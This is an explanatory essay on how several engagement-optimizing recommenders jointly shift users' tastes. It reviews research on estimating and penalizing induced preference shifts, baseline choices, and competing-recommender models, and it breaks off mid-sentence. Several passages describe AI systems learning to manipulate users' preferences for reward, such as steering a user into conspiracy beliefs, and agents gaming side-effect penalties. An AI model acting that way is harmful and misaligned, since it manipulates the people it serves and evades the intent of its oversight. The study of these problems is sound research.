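# Several engagement-optimizing recommenders shifting the preferences of the same users

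## How several recommenders come to share one user's tastes

A recommender is a system that chooses which items a user sees, usually by predicting how the user will respond. Recommenders fill the feeds on Instagram and TikTok, pick the next video on YouTube and sort the products on Amazon. Many of the firms that run them make their money from advertising, so they tune them for engagement, meaning behaviour a platform can record and profit from, such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits. A recommender can also change its users' tastes, since what someone watches this month may affect what they like next month. Most people now use several of these services, and their tastes respond to all of them, but each firm sees mainly its own logs and counts only its own revenue. It isn't obvious whether competition among the firms strengthens or weakens the pressure on tastes, or how to measure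 one firm's part in it.

The largest catalogues hold hundreds of millions of items, too many for one model to score every time someone opens an app. Platforms therefore work in two stages, which Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, describe as part of a history of software that acts for users. The first stage retrieves candidates from the catalogue. A scoring model then ranks them based on past behaviour, and further layers apply safety and content rules. When Twitter published its recommendation code in March 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* identified it as a standard engagement-prediction algorithm of the kind most major platforms use. Models learned how to rank tweets from records of how users had engaged with earlier ones, but the release did not include those models. The service, now called X, released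 the code behind its For You feed in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026).

The firm chooses what the score predicts. YouTube ranked videos largely by click-through rate until about 2011 or 2012, when it switched to watch time and session length. Gamba and colleagues find two explanations in the literature and in YouTube's own statements. One is that ranking by clicks rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, so watch time was a better sign that viewers found a video worth finishing. The other is that watch time converts directly into advertising impressions. Both can be true, and researchers still disagree about whether watch time tracks satisfaction. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) gives a formal version of the incentive. It defines an "engagement learner" as a system whose payoff is the sum of the ratings that all users reveal through their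 behaviour. Users' true preferences are in a separate matrix and are not part of that sum.

The gap between engagement and welfare matters even for a firm with good intentions. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have hoped the host would take the bowl away. The paper's model splits the user into an impulsive self, which goes on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, and a forward-looking self, which at some point has had enough. Let p be the probability that the impulsive self takes over after any given item. Under the model's assumptions, the user consumes an average of p/(1 − p) more items after the forward-looking self has had enough, which is one item at p = 0.5 and nine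 at p = 0.9. The platform records a longer session, as it would if the content had improved. In the model, more engagement can therefore accompany either more or less welfare, depending on how the content has changed.

### Telling a new taste from a new habit or a new menu

That model is about people who do things they don't want to do. A preference shift, by contrast, is a change in what a user likes or chooses that comes from what the user saw. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) define a preference broadly as any mental process, reflective or automatic, that produces a sense of liking or disliking something. Drawing on psychology, they hold that people do what they like and also come to like what they find themselves doing.

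Suppose a recommender shows chess clips to a woman with no interest in chess, because people with similar histories watched them. She watches a few, becomes interested, and a month later is searching for chess herself. The model is then retrained on her new behaviour and shows her more chess. The platform cannot tell from her viewing record alone whether it found a taste she already had or created one. Franklin and colleagues call for research on this loop but do not measure it, so their paper is better evidence that the mechanism is plausible than that its effect is large. They also point out that people have preferences about what they prefer and how they come to prefer it. A shift in preferences is therefore not harmful in itself, since the viewer may be glad she learned to like chess but regret picking up a taste for online quarrels.

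More chess in her log doesn't necessarily mean that she likes chess more than before. She may have got into the habit of opening the app at lunch and watching whatever comes up, or the feed may carry more chess while she watches the same fraction of it. A clean test would be to offer her the same menu before and after, away from the app's prompts, and see whether she now picks chess more often. Franklin and colleagues would draw the line slightly differently, since their definition includes automatic motives, and they count habits among these. The distinction is still useful because a taste for chess goes with her to every other service she uses, while a habit of opening one app may stay with that app and a change of menu certainly does.

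Users' behaviour can stay changed because their feed has changed, even if their tastes have not. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized field experiment on a temporary campaign that a platform ran to promote a social good. Engagement rose during the campaign and stayed up after it ended. The paper attributes this to the recommender, which had learned from the behaviour the campaign induced and had reallocated the feed among categories of content. Conversion rates and differences among users helped distinguish this explanation from pure persuasion or novelty. The campaign may also have changed what people liked, but the sustained engagement alone doesn't show that it did.

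Users may also act differently on purpose. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models users whose preferences stay fixed but who adjust some of their actions to steer the algorithm. For example, the chess viewer might skip a clip she would enjoy so that her feed doesn't fill up with similar ones. The paper distinguishes this from work in which preferences evolve under the algorithm's influence. Deliberate steering and a change in preferences could be hard to tell apart in a click log.

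Measuring a shift in a user's preferences requires a baseline of how they would have developed without the influence being measured. Her tastes on the day she joined are not a suitable baseline, because people change anyway. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who sometimes ignore recommendations to protect their innate preferences. It draws on hedonic adaptation, the idea from psychology that people drift back to an earlier opinion after a temporary change, so consuming less recommended content should let users return to their earlier opinions.

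Muting a topic looks like a weaker remedy for someone with four feeds. If she mutes chess on one app and the other three keep serving it, her total exposure may hardly fall. There are also two possible baselines for her tastes: what she would like if one app vanished and the rest carried on, and what she would like if all four vanished. A study of a single platform normally estimates only the first.

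### How many services people use at once

People commonly use several competing services in the same period, which economists call multi-homing. According to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 Americans Regularly Get News on TikTok* (2026), 84% of US adults use YouTube, 70% Facebook, 51% Instagram, 37% TikTok, 33% WhatsApp, 31% LinkedIn, 25% Reddit and 18% X. Those shares add up to 349%, so the average adult uses about three and a half of the eight. Pew's yearly fact sheet, *Americans' Use of Social Media in 2026*, is based on a survey of 5,511 adults between January and June, with a margin of error of 1.8 points.

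The number of platforms people use varies widely around the average. For *Social Media Platform Use Around the World* (2026), Pew Research Center asked people in 37 countries about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and Snapchat. In the United States, 37% of adults use at least three of the five, 45% use one or two, and 14% use none. In Malaysia 59% use three or more, compared with 16% in Germany. All of these counts are low because they leave out YouTube, the most widely used platform in Pew's American figures. Use also varies a lot with age. In the median country, 77% of people aged 18 to 34 use Instagram and 64% use TikTok, compared with 29% and 26% of those over 50.

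DataReportal's *Global social media statistics* (2026), part of a commercial series, gives much higher numbers. Based on surveys by the research company GWI in 53 large economies, it reports that the typical social media user visits 6.66 platforms a month and spends 19 hours and 18 minutes a week on them. The number of platforms has fallen slightly, from 6.86 in late 2024 and 6.75 in the second quarter of 2025, according to DataReportal's *Digital 2026*. The numbers are higher than Pew's partly because GWI surveys internet users while Pew surveys all adults, and partly because GWI's list of services is longer. Both lists include WhatsApp, which people use mainly to send messages, so neither counts only recommenders. Three or four recommenders is a reasonable working estimate for an American adult.

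### A worked example of shared cost and shared gain

The following example uses invented numbers and leaves out a great deal, but it shows why no single firm bears the full effect of what the firms do together.

Let n platforms serve the same user. Platform i picks an intensity a_i, which stands for how hard its recommender pushes the user towards material that holds attention now and wears the user out later. The platform gains b·a_i at once. The user's future use of all the platforms falls by kA²/2, where A is the total of all the intensities and the loss is in the same units as the gain. The platforms share that loss equally, so the profit of platform i is

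b·a_i − kA²/(2n).

A platform that raises its intensity by one unit gains b. This makes the n platforms together lose kA in future use, where A is their total intensity, but the platform that raised its intensity loses only kA/n. Each platform therefore keeps raising its intensity until b = kA/n, which brings the total to A = nb/k. A single owner of all n platforms would bear the full loss of kA and stop at A = b/k. With four platforms and b = k = 1, total intensity is 4 under separate firms and 1 under a single owner.

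At A = 4 the separate firms gain 4 between them and lose 8, so each ends up at −1 if they push equally hard, while the joint owner makes a profit of ½. A firm that holds back alone does even worse. If it drops to zero while the others stay put, it still bears a quarter of the remaining loss of 4.5, which leaves it at −1.125. The others then have a reason to push harder until the total is back at 4, which leaves the firm that held back at −2. The part of the loss that each firm imposes on the rest is an externality, a cost or benefit of one firm's action that falls on others and that the firm ignores.

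Because the loss depends on the square of A, several platforms together cause more harm than the sum of what each would cause alone. One platform acting alone at intensity 1 would cause a loss of ½, so four measured separately would add up to 2. Together, the four cause a loss of 8. A researcher who studied each platform on people who used no others, and then added up the results, would miss three quarters of the damage. This gap depends on the assumption that harm grows faster than exposure. If the loss were proportional to A, the separate losses would add up to the combined loss, though each of the four firms would still ignore three quarters of what it caused. Real platforms also compete for users' time, and fuller models of how addictive platforms choose to be account for this. Each platform also retrains on behaviour that the others have helped to alter.

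The shared-cost case resembles an overgrazed pasture, and several writers have described attention in those terms. Belgroun, Michel and Gandon (2025), in *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time*, credit Matthew Crawford (2015) with the concept of an "attentional commons", a resource shared like air or water, and cite Wagner (2015) for the possibility of its "tragedy". In economics, a commons is rivalrous, meaning one party's use leaves less for the others, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can keep users out. Attention is plainly rivalrous. Belgroun and colleagues admit that its non-excludability is less clear, because a person can in principle choose one book over another, but they argue that notifications and similar devices catch attention against a person's will. They propose taxing attention capture so that platforms pay for the harm they now ignore. In the example above, a charge of ¾ per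 unit of intensity would lower the four firms' total to the joint owner's.

Now turn the case round. Suppose that a_i stands for effort spent on cultivating a taste that every platform can later profit from. One service might show newcomers long documentaries and put up with poor watch times for months, and once people have learned to enjoy documentaries they watch them everywhere. The gain is gA in total, which the platforms share equally, and each pays its own cost of c·a_i²/2. The profit of platform i is now

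gA/n − c·a_i²/2.

Each platform gains only g/n from a further unit of effort, so it stops at a_i = g/(nc), and the n platforms together reach A = g/c. A joint owner would gain all of g from each unit, so it would set a_i = g/c on every platform and reach A = ng/c. With n = 4 and g = c = 1, total effort is 1 for the separate firms and 4 for the joint owner, the reverse of the first case. Total profit is ⅞ for the separate firms and 2 for the joint owner, so in this case the separate firms do less shaping than would maximize their combined profit.

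So competition can raise or lower the total amount of preference shaping. Separate firms shape more than a joint owner would when each keeps the gain from its shaping but shares the cost with the others, and less when each bears the cost but shares the gain. A real feed probably involves some of both, and the balance may vary by type of content.

Neither total measures what is good for the user. "Too much" and "too little" are judged here by the firms' joint profit, and a joint owner who works four times as hard to cultivate a taste might be cultivating a taste for documentaries or for gambling clips.

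In both cases, n is the number of owners, not apps, because a firm with two apps has reason to consider how one affects the other. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, for example. If these count as one, the 3.5 services that the average American adult uses belong to between 2.6 and 3 firms.

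## Estimating and penalizing the preference shift one recommender causes

The four-platform example treated each platform's push on the user as known. A real firm has to estimate how far its recommender shifts people's preferences, preferably before millions of people use it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method for doing this with a single recommender. The method makes explicit what a firm would have to assume, and some of those assumptions fail once the user has several feeds.

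Their main concern is reinforcement learning, training in which software learns by trial and error to maximize its total reward over time. If some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, a recommender can raise its total by moving people towards the easy ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe in them. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one and gains 100 each time after that, so it breaks even at the second step and is ahead from the third. A system that plans more than two steps ahead will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

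### A user whose tastes can move

In the 2022 model, a user has preferences u that nobody can observe. At each step the recommender shows her a slate, meaning a list of items, and she picks one. An item x is worth u·x to her. In the simulations, preferences and items are directions on a circle, so this value is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 for a perfect match, 0 for an item at right angles to her taste and −1 for its opposite. The probability that she picks x is proportional to

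(share of x in the slate) × e^(β u·x),

where β stands for how predictably she follows her taste. At β = 0 she picks at random from whatever is there.

Her preferences then change in response to the slate. Carroll and colleagues modelled this change in simulated users by adapting an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences and lean towards convenient ones. The simulated users expect the next feed to look like the most common items in the current one, and they become more likely to adopt tastes that such a feed would satisfy. For example, a woman who expects a feed full of chess will get more out of it if she likes chess.

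### Predicting the effect of an untried recommender

A platform's logs contain slates and choices but no preferences. Carroll and colleagues train a neural network that takes a user's history and outputs a probability distribution over her current preferences. The choice formula turns that distribution into a prediction of her next choice, and training adjusts the network whenever the prediction is poor. Since the history includes the slates, the network also learns how preferences respond to them.

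The method relies heavily on the choice formula to distinguish a change in a user's preferences from a change in the options she is shown. Even with the formula, different beliefs about her preferences can lead to the same predicted choices. When Carroll and colleagues gave the network a somewhat wrong β, its estimates remained fairly accurate. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes another problem, which affects real logs. A recommender that underestimates a user's interest in a topic rarely shows it to her, so the logs contain little behaviour that could correct the estimate.

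To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the method starts from a user's existing log and estimates what she likes now. The new recommender then picks a slate, the network simulates her choice, and both go into her history as if they had happened. Repeating this for many steps and averaging over many simulated futures gives a forecast of her preferences under a system she has never used. The variety in the old logs limits the forecast's accuracy, because the new slates may look quite different from those in the network's training data.

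Carroll and colleagues also use a person's later behaviour to estimate what she liked when she joined, then simulate her whole history under a different recommender. They do this because the current system may already have changed people's preferences a lot, and a forecast that begins today would take those changed preferences as its starting point.

### Safe shifts and the penalty

Predicting how a user's preferences will change doesn't show whether the change is bad. Carroll and colleagues choose some "safe shifts", ways preferences might develop that they are willing to trust, and flag a recommender if its users' preferences end up far from them. This lets them avoid defining good and bad changes. In one safe shift, the user's initial preferences stay the same. In the other, which they call natural preference shifts, her preferences change as they would have under a recommender that picked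 items at random. Their ideal baseline would be a person who could take in all the available content and had full control over how her tastes developed. They use a random feed as a practical substitute because at least no algorithm is choosing the direction of change.

The distance from a safe course is a difference in engagement. Take the items that the user picked, score them by her current preferences, and score them again by the preferences she would have had on the safe course:

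D = sum over all steps of (u_now·x − u_safe·x).

Suppose a user started at 130° on the circle, the recommender has moved her to 270°, and she picks an item at 270°. The item is worth 1 to her now and would have been worth cos 140°, or −0.77, to her earlier self, so this step adds 1.77 to the distance D. An item at 200° would be worth 0.34 to both selves and would add nothing, although her taste has moved just as far. D therefore measures how much her two selves would disagree about the items she picks, which is not quite the same as how much her taste has changed.

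The training objective is ordinary engagement minus a multiple of D for each safe course. This rearranges to a weighted sum of three scores for the same items, one each by the user's current, initial and random-feed preferences. Carroll and colleagues weight the three equally. A recommender that shifts a user's preferences to 270° still gets the first score but does worse on the other two. The recommender can be trained on simulated users, so no real person has to use the early versions.

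### What the recommenders did in simulation

The simulated users' preferences began near 130° on a circle. Carroll and colleagues made β, which sets how strongly users favor items that match their preferences, peak at 1 near 80° and at 4 near 270°. When a slate holds equal shares of a perfect match and an item at right angles to it, a user near 80° prefers the match by odds of 2.7 to 1, and a user near 270° by about 55 to 1. A recommender can therefore get more engagement from users near 270°. The team trained the network on three quarters of 10,000 ten-step histories and tested it on the rest. Its estimates on the test histories were close to those calculated from the true rules of preference change.

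Without a penalty, the reinforcement-learning recommender moved users' preferences far from where they started and concentrated them around one point. A myopic recommender, which counts only the next choice, had a weaker version of the same effect. With a random feed, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted towards 80° instead. The table gives Carroll and colleagues' three scores for recommenders trained directly on the simulated users.

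| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalized reinforcement learner had the highest sum of the three scores, about 16, against 6.3 for the unpenalized one. This sum is exactly what the penalized system was trained to maximize, so the result shows that the penalty works as an optimization target, not that users were better off. The penalized system also served items that suited people's old tastes better than their current ones (6.21 against 5.28), so it leaned towards keeping their tastes as they were. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but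 few advertising businesses would accept it voluntarily.

A firm would have to rely on the learned network instead of the true rules. By the network's estimates, the penalized system still scored higher than the unpenalized one, but the estimates could be far off. When the unpenalized reinforcement learner was scored by the preferences users would have under a random feed, its estimated score was 2.05 and its true score was −1.09. The random baseline was also easy to predict here, because about 40% of the slates in the training data were ones a random recommender would have shown. A commercial log would probably contain very few such slates.

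All of this evidence comes from simulated users, in an environment that Carroll and colleagues designed so that a recommender would gain by shifting preferences. They acknowledge this and add that real settings may not all reward such shifts. The result shows that a recommender can learn to steer people's preferences without anyone telling it to, but not how often real recommenders do.

### What later work supports and disputes

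Later theoretical work raises the same concern using other models. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses a contextual bandit, a common algorithm that learns from feedback on each recommendation and balances trying new items against repeating successful ones. The bandit treats users' tastes as fixed, but in the model they drift towards whatever it recommends. The more it repeats successful items, the more it can polarize preferences. This is consistent with the weaker herding caused by the myopic recommender, which also doesn't plan to change users' preferences.

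If unplanned influence is common, removing the incentive to influence users won't be enough to prevent it. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) tried to remove that incentive by rewarding a recommender only for gains that don't come through changes in users' preferences. Training scores each recommendation by how well it would have done if the user's tastes had followed a default course. In simulation, this slowed preference drift with no real loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even a random recommender caused some drift, because the simulated users always grew more interested in what they saw. This is also a reason not to use a random feed as the "natural" baseline.

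Users may also be less passive than the 2022 model assumes. Its simulated users must pick something from every slate. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) simulates people who control their own clicking. Those who kept clicking at a fixed rate ended furthest from their original opinion, and those who steadily clicked less always returned to it. A third group kept within a chosen distance of their original opinion by adjusting their clicking. These results are also simulated, but they suggest that a model without an option to skip will overstate the drift for users who notice it and object to it.

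Carroll has become more critical of the baselines. In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals for a system whose user's preferences can change, including goals based on the user's initial preferences and on how those preferences would naturally change. They find that each goal either leaves some incentive for unwanted influence or makes the system so cautious that it may do nothing. None of the works above tests the penalty on real people.

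### Five recommenders, each within its limit

Suppose a regulator lets each recommender shift a user's taste by at most 0.02 a month, and one user has five recommenders. Her taste is the share of quarrelsome political clips among her picks from a fixed menu, and it starts at 0.20. Each system raises it by the full 0.02 and the effects add up, so after one month it is 0.30. Each firm then calculates that her taste would have been 0.28 without its own feed, because that baseline includes the other four feeds. Each firm therefore reports a shift of 0.02 and passes, although her taste has shifted by 0.10 in total.

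After six months she is at 0.80. If the firms re-estimate the baseline every month, each uses her value at the start of the sixth month, 0.70, and again reports a shift of 0.02. The measured shift depends on both choices.

| Whose influence the baseline removes | Baseline re-estimated each month | Baseline fixed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| One firm's | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| All five firms' | 0.10 | 0.60 |

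A firm that fixed its baseline at the start would measure its own accumulated drift but still miss the drift from the other four firms. Pooling the firms' drift without fixing the baseline would give 0.10 every month, not the accumulated total.

The monthly problem also appears, in another form, in AI research on side effects. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) considers a robot that puts a vase on a conveyor belt, from which it later falls and breaks. If the baseline restarts at every step, the vase is already on the belt in the baseline by the time it breaks, so the robot receives no penalty. At each step, the paper's remedy projects what would happen with and without the robot's latest action and penalizes the robot for the later difference. The same remedy would count a recommendation's effect on taste even if it took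 months to appear. It wouldn't help with a monthly allowance, which exempts the first 0.02 every month however well the firm measures the shift.

The total reaches 0.10 a month only if all five recommenders push in the same direction. If three push one way and two the other, the net shift is 0.02. If a coin toss set each one's direction, the typical shift (the root mean square) would be about 0.045. In the 2022 simulation, the profitable spot at 270° was a feature of the users, so five engagement-driven recommenders trained separately on the same people might well all push toward it. Recommenders with opposed aims could instead cancel each other's effects or leave people at two extremes.

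The penalty can go wrong when a user has several feeds. Suppose one of the five firms estimates natural preference shifts from its own logs. Those logs record the drift caused by the other four feeds but not the slates those feeds showed, so the network is likely to treat the drift as the user's own development. The firm's "natural" baseline for the first month is then 0.28 rather than 0.20, and one of the three terms in its training goal rewards the firm for serving the taste its rivals created. If all five firms use the method, each counts the others' influence as natural. The term for initial preferences still pulls the other way, but it does little for someone who joined this service after years on the other four.

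A regulator could instead cap the total shift. If five systems shared a cap of 0.02 equally, each would be limited to 0.004, and given the errors in the simulated scores, there is little reason to think firms could enforce so small a limit. Splitting the cap by performative power, the largest average change each firm could cause by changing its algorithm, would still require an estimate of every firm's influence. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* describes users who stay within a set distance of their original opinion, which in effect caps the total shift. Because this limit applies to the opinion rather than to each firm's share of the change, it would in principle cover all five feeds, provided users can tell how far they have moved.

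### What to measure the shift against

Even with pooled data and a fixed starting date, someone has to choose the baseline. For five recommenders, the obvious baseline is life with no recommenders, which would count all of their joint influence but is hard to estimate. Few people live that way, and those who do presumably differ from everyone else in other respects. It is also unclear what other people would do without feeds. They might watch television or spend more time with friends, and either would shape their tastes too. Carroll and colleagues concede that a baseline of inaction is hard to define in practice, and argue that designers should be more careful about influence where defining that baseline is especially hard.

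A field experiment can partly estimate this shift. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports one in which treated users received recommendations based on a randomly chosen other user's profile, which broke the link between their own tastes and their feed. This is a real-world counterpart to the random recommender, but another user's feed is not neutral, and a person with average tastes might notice little change. The experiment also altered only one platform.

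A no-recommender baseline can also create bad incentives. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, then puts it back to reduce its penalty, because the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing. Similarly, a recommender that had helped a man lose interest in gambling clips would reduce its penalty by leading him back to them.

The user's earlier self is easier to estimate and gives all five firms the same reference point, provided that they agree on a date. But using it as the baseline penalizes every later change, whatever the cause. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, a robot that must keep the world as it found it takes sushi off a conveyor belt so that a hungry diner cannot eat it. A recommender under the same rule would have an incentive to work against an interest its user had picked up from a friend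 or an evening class. And if other feeds had already influenced the earlier self, the rule would preserve that influence. If Bob believed in conspiracy theories on the chosen date, he would keep getting them, and asking him again each year might not help, because he would say he wanted more.

A system that serves a user's earlier preferences can also make the user miserable later. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that acts on this ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

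The remaining candidate is the user's considered judgement, meaning what she would want with full information, time to reflect and nobody pressuring her. This standard allows changes that she would welcome. Franklin and colleagues object that these conditions are themselves preferences about preferences. Some people feel that their true wants emerge in emotional moments, not in calm reflection, and a standard based on reflection excludes their view from the start. There is also a practical difficulty, because a user who has spent ten years with five feeds will reflect using beliefs that those feeds helped to form.

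To avoid choosing one self over the others, the 2024 paper proposes allowing influence only when every self the person could become would rate the outcome at least as highly as inaction. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes this test. The rule might permit more where a person's possible selves agree, for instance about learning to read. With five recommenders, the possible selves include any that the five could produce together, so there are probably more of them and agreement is probably harder to find.

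A no-recommender baseline with a fixed starting date is the least misleading of these for measuring the total shift, because it excludes the influence of all five firms. It measures the size of the shift but doesn't measure whether the user welcomed it. Asking her is a better way to find that out, even though her answer will be imperfect.

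## Two recommenders serving one population

The five recommenders in the regulator's example each moved a woman's taste by a fixed amount, whatever the others did. In practice, she can leave a service whose recommendations she dislikes, and it then loses its influence over her. In two small models, people from the same population choose between two recommenders. Recommendations change people's tastes in the first model, while in the second, tastes are fixed and the firms compete as they learn them.

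### An urn of tastes

*Influencing Bandits* (Nadkarni, Manjunath and Moharir, 2024) starts with a single recommender designed to change people's tastes. Suppose it serves chess fans (type 1) and cookery fans (type 2), and shows each visitor one clip, either chess (item 1) or cookery (item 2). An urn of coloured balls represents the population. If 60 of its 100 balls have the chess colour, the next visitor is a chess fan with probability 0.6. The recommender receives the visitor's type before it selects a clip.

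The reward matrix b_ij gives the probability that a visitor of type i likes item j. The following values are invented:

| | Likes a chess clip | Likes a cookery clip |
|---|---|---|
| Chess fan | b11 = 0.9 | b12 = 0.3 |
| Cookery fan | b21 = 0.4 | b22 = 0.8 |

The matrix stays fixed while the mix of types changes. In the decreasing-influence version, every visit adds a ball to the urn. The ball has the clip's colour if the visitor likes the clip, and the other colour if she doesn't. Each new ball changes the mix less as the urn fills up, so the population's tastes gradually become harder to shift. Nadkarni and colleagues compare this to Yelp, where each new review of a restaurant moves its average rating less than the one before. In the constant-influence version, the number of balls stays the same, and one ball changes colour whenever a visitor likes the other type's clip or dislikes her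 own type's.

Let d1 be the probability that a chess fan's visit counts in favour of cookery, and d2 the probability that a cookery fan's visit counts in favour of chess. The share of chess fans, z, settles where the two flows balance, at z·d1 = (1 − z)·d2, which gives

z = d2/(d1 + d2).

The starting share has no effect on this long-run value.

A recommender that optimizes only for likes shows everyone their preferred item. Chess fans then reject 10% of their clips and cookery fans 20%, so d1 = 0.1, d2 = 0.2 and z is about 67%. If the population began evenly split, this recommender would shift it towards chess as a side effect.

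A recommender that maximizes the number of chess fans shows chess to everyone. Cookery fans now like only 40% of what they see instead of 80%, but each of those likes counts for chess, so d2 rises to 0.4 and z to 80%, the best possible result with these numbers.

In general, the recommender should show whichever clip is more likely to add a chess ball. A chess fan adds one with probability b11 after seeing a chess clip, and with probability 1 − b12 after seeing a cookery clip, by disliking it. The recommender should therefore show her chess only if b11 + b12 is more than 1. By the same reasoning, it should show a cookery fan chess if b21 + b22 is more than 1, and cookery if the sum is less.

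The rule can lead to odd behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, b11 = 0.7, b12 = 0.1, b21 = 0.3 and b22 = 0.5, and showing everyone only cookery clips produces the most chess fans. Chess fans dislike 90% of the cookery clips, which reinforces their preference for chess more often than chess clips would, and cookery fans dislike half of them. The population ends up 83% chess fans.

This depends on the assumption that anyone who dislikes one item moves towards the other. A person bored by a cookery clip could instead lose interest in both items. Nadkarni and colleagues also extend the model to more than two items. In that version, a fan disappointed by her favourite item may turn to any of the others, so disappointing her is a less reliable way to win her over to a particular one.

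The two versions of the model have the same best policy and long-run mix, but they approach that mix at very different speeds. Suppose the urn starts with 100 balls, half of each colour, and the recommender shows everyone chess. With constant influence, the expected share of chess fans is almost 80% after 1,000 visits. With decreasing influence, it is about 71% after 1,000 visits and only 77% after 10,000.

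If the reward matrix is unknown, the recommender has to experiment to estimate it. When its influence on users declines over time, the early experiments happen while tastes are easiest to change. In the paper's simulations, a method that kept adjusting its choices as its estimates improved did much better than one that experimented for a set period and then committed to a policy.

### Two systems with opposite aims

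Nadkarni and colleagues then add a second recommender. S1 aims for more type 1 users and S2 for more type 2 users. A popularity matrix holds each user type's score for each system. If chess fans' scores are 6 for S1 and 4 for S2, a chess fan goes to S1 with probability 0.6. When she likes the clip she sees there, S1's score among chess fans rises by one, and when she dislikes it, S2's score rises instead. Her reaction also changes the urn, as before.

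To be popular, each system should now show everyone their preferred item, but to shape tastes it may have to show people something they like less, and they may then leave. Nadkarni and colleagues ask whether some pair of strategies balances the two aims in equilibrium, but they don't answer the question. In their simulations, each system tries only to shape tastes. They call this two-system study preliminary, and it consists of plots for four reward matrices, without proofs.

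The simulations show two patterns. In the "uniform" one, the best shaping policy for one system happens to be showing all users the item they prefer, while the best policy for its opponent is showing them the item they like less. The first system becomes more popular with both types of user. In one of these simulations, S1 has this advantage, and after 1,000 steps type 1 users are in the majority, though a smaller one than S1 would have achieved alone.

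In the "polarized" pattern, one system shows everyone item 1 and the other shows everyone item 2. Each type of user then tends to move to the system that shows its preferred item, so the two systems end up with different audiences. In one of the two polarized simulations, the audiences are swapped. S1, whose objective favors type 1 users, shows everyone item 2 to try to make them dislike it, which instead attracts mostly type 2 users.

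The chess and cookery numbers belong to the polarized pattern. Its long-run mix follows from the model's rules if visits to S2 change the scores in the same way as visits to S1. Chess fans dislike 10% of what S1 shows them and 70% of what S2 shows them, so S1's share of their visits settles at 0.7/(0.1 + 0.7), or 87.5%. By the same calculation, S1 gets 25% of cookery fans' visits. Putting these shares into d1 and d2 gives the long-run mix, and repeating the calculation for other strategies gives the rest of the table.

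| Strategies | Chess fans in the population | S1's share of all visits |
|---|---|---|
| S1 alone, shaping | 80% | 100% |
| S2 alone, shaping | 40% | 0% |
| Both shaping | 67% | 67% |
| S1 seeks popularity, S2 shapes | 62% | 73% |
| S1 shapes, S2 seeks popularity | 71% | 43% |
| Both seek popularity | 67% | 50% |

When both systems act to shift tastes, the population ends up with exactly the same mix of preferences as when both optimize only for likes. The match is exact only because each row of the reward matrix adds up to 1.2, but opposed efforts will partly cancel with other numbers too. An experiment that removed one system would still show a large effect. Without S1 the share of chess fans would fall from 67% to 40%, and without S2 it would rise to 80%.

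The table also quantifies the trade-off that the paper leaves open. If S2 stops shaping while S1 continues, S2's share of visits rises from 33% to 57%, and the share of cookery fans falls by only about 5 points. If S1 stopped shaping, the share of its preferred type would fall by about as much, but S1 would gain only 6 points of visits. In this example, the less popular system has far more reason to give people what they like. A firm paid by the visit would probably stop shaping if it were in S2's position, but a political campaign might not.

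The urn model doesn't track individual users. Each visitor is drawn anew from the population, so nobody carries a history from one system to the other. The simulated systems also try to persuade users toward a fixed goal, which is closer to advertising than to a feed tuned for engagement. The closest case to a pair of engagement-driven recommenders is the last row of the table, where both systems optimize for popularity and tastes still drift.

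### Competing to learn fixed tastes

The user in the other model is an individual who moves between two platforms over time. In *How Does Competition Affect Exploration vs. Exploitation?* (2022; published in *Management Science* in 2024), Cao, Ma and colleagues ask how competition changes the way platforms learn what she likes.

A platform can offer a user mass-market content, which everyone likes with probability c, or one of two kinds of niche content. She likes the kind that suits her with probability α and the other kind with probability 1 − α, where α > c > ½. The platform doesn't know which kind suits her. It starts with a probability λ that its best guess is right and updates λ from her reactions. Only her reactions to niche content are informative, because everyone is equally likely to like mass-market content.

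This is a bandit problem, like the one in Lankireddy and colleagues' model. The platform exploits when it offers whatever she is most likely to enjoy now, and explores when it offers niche content she is less likely to enjoy in order to learn about her. Time is continuous, so her reactions arrive as a noisy stream, and λ rises and falls with them. If λ falls to some threshold, the platform switches from niche to mass-market content. It then learns nothing more about her, so it never switches back.

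Take α = 0.8 and c = 0.7, values that Cao and colleagues use in one of their illustrations. A myopic platform switches when niche content becomes less likely to please her than mass-market content. That happens at

λ* = (c − (1 − α))/(2α − 1) = 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83.

A forward-looking monopolist also values what it learns, so it keeps going to a lower threshold. The gap is easiest to see in odds, λ/(1 − λ). The myopic platform switches when the odds that its guess is right fall to (α + c − 1)/(α − c), which is 5 to 1 here. The monopolist waits until they fall to

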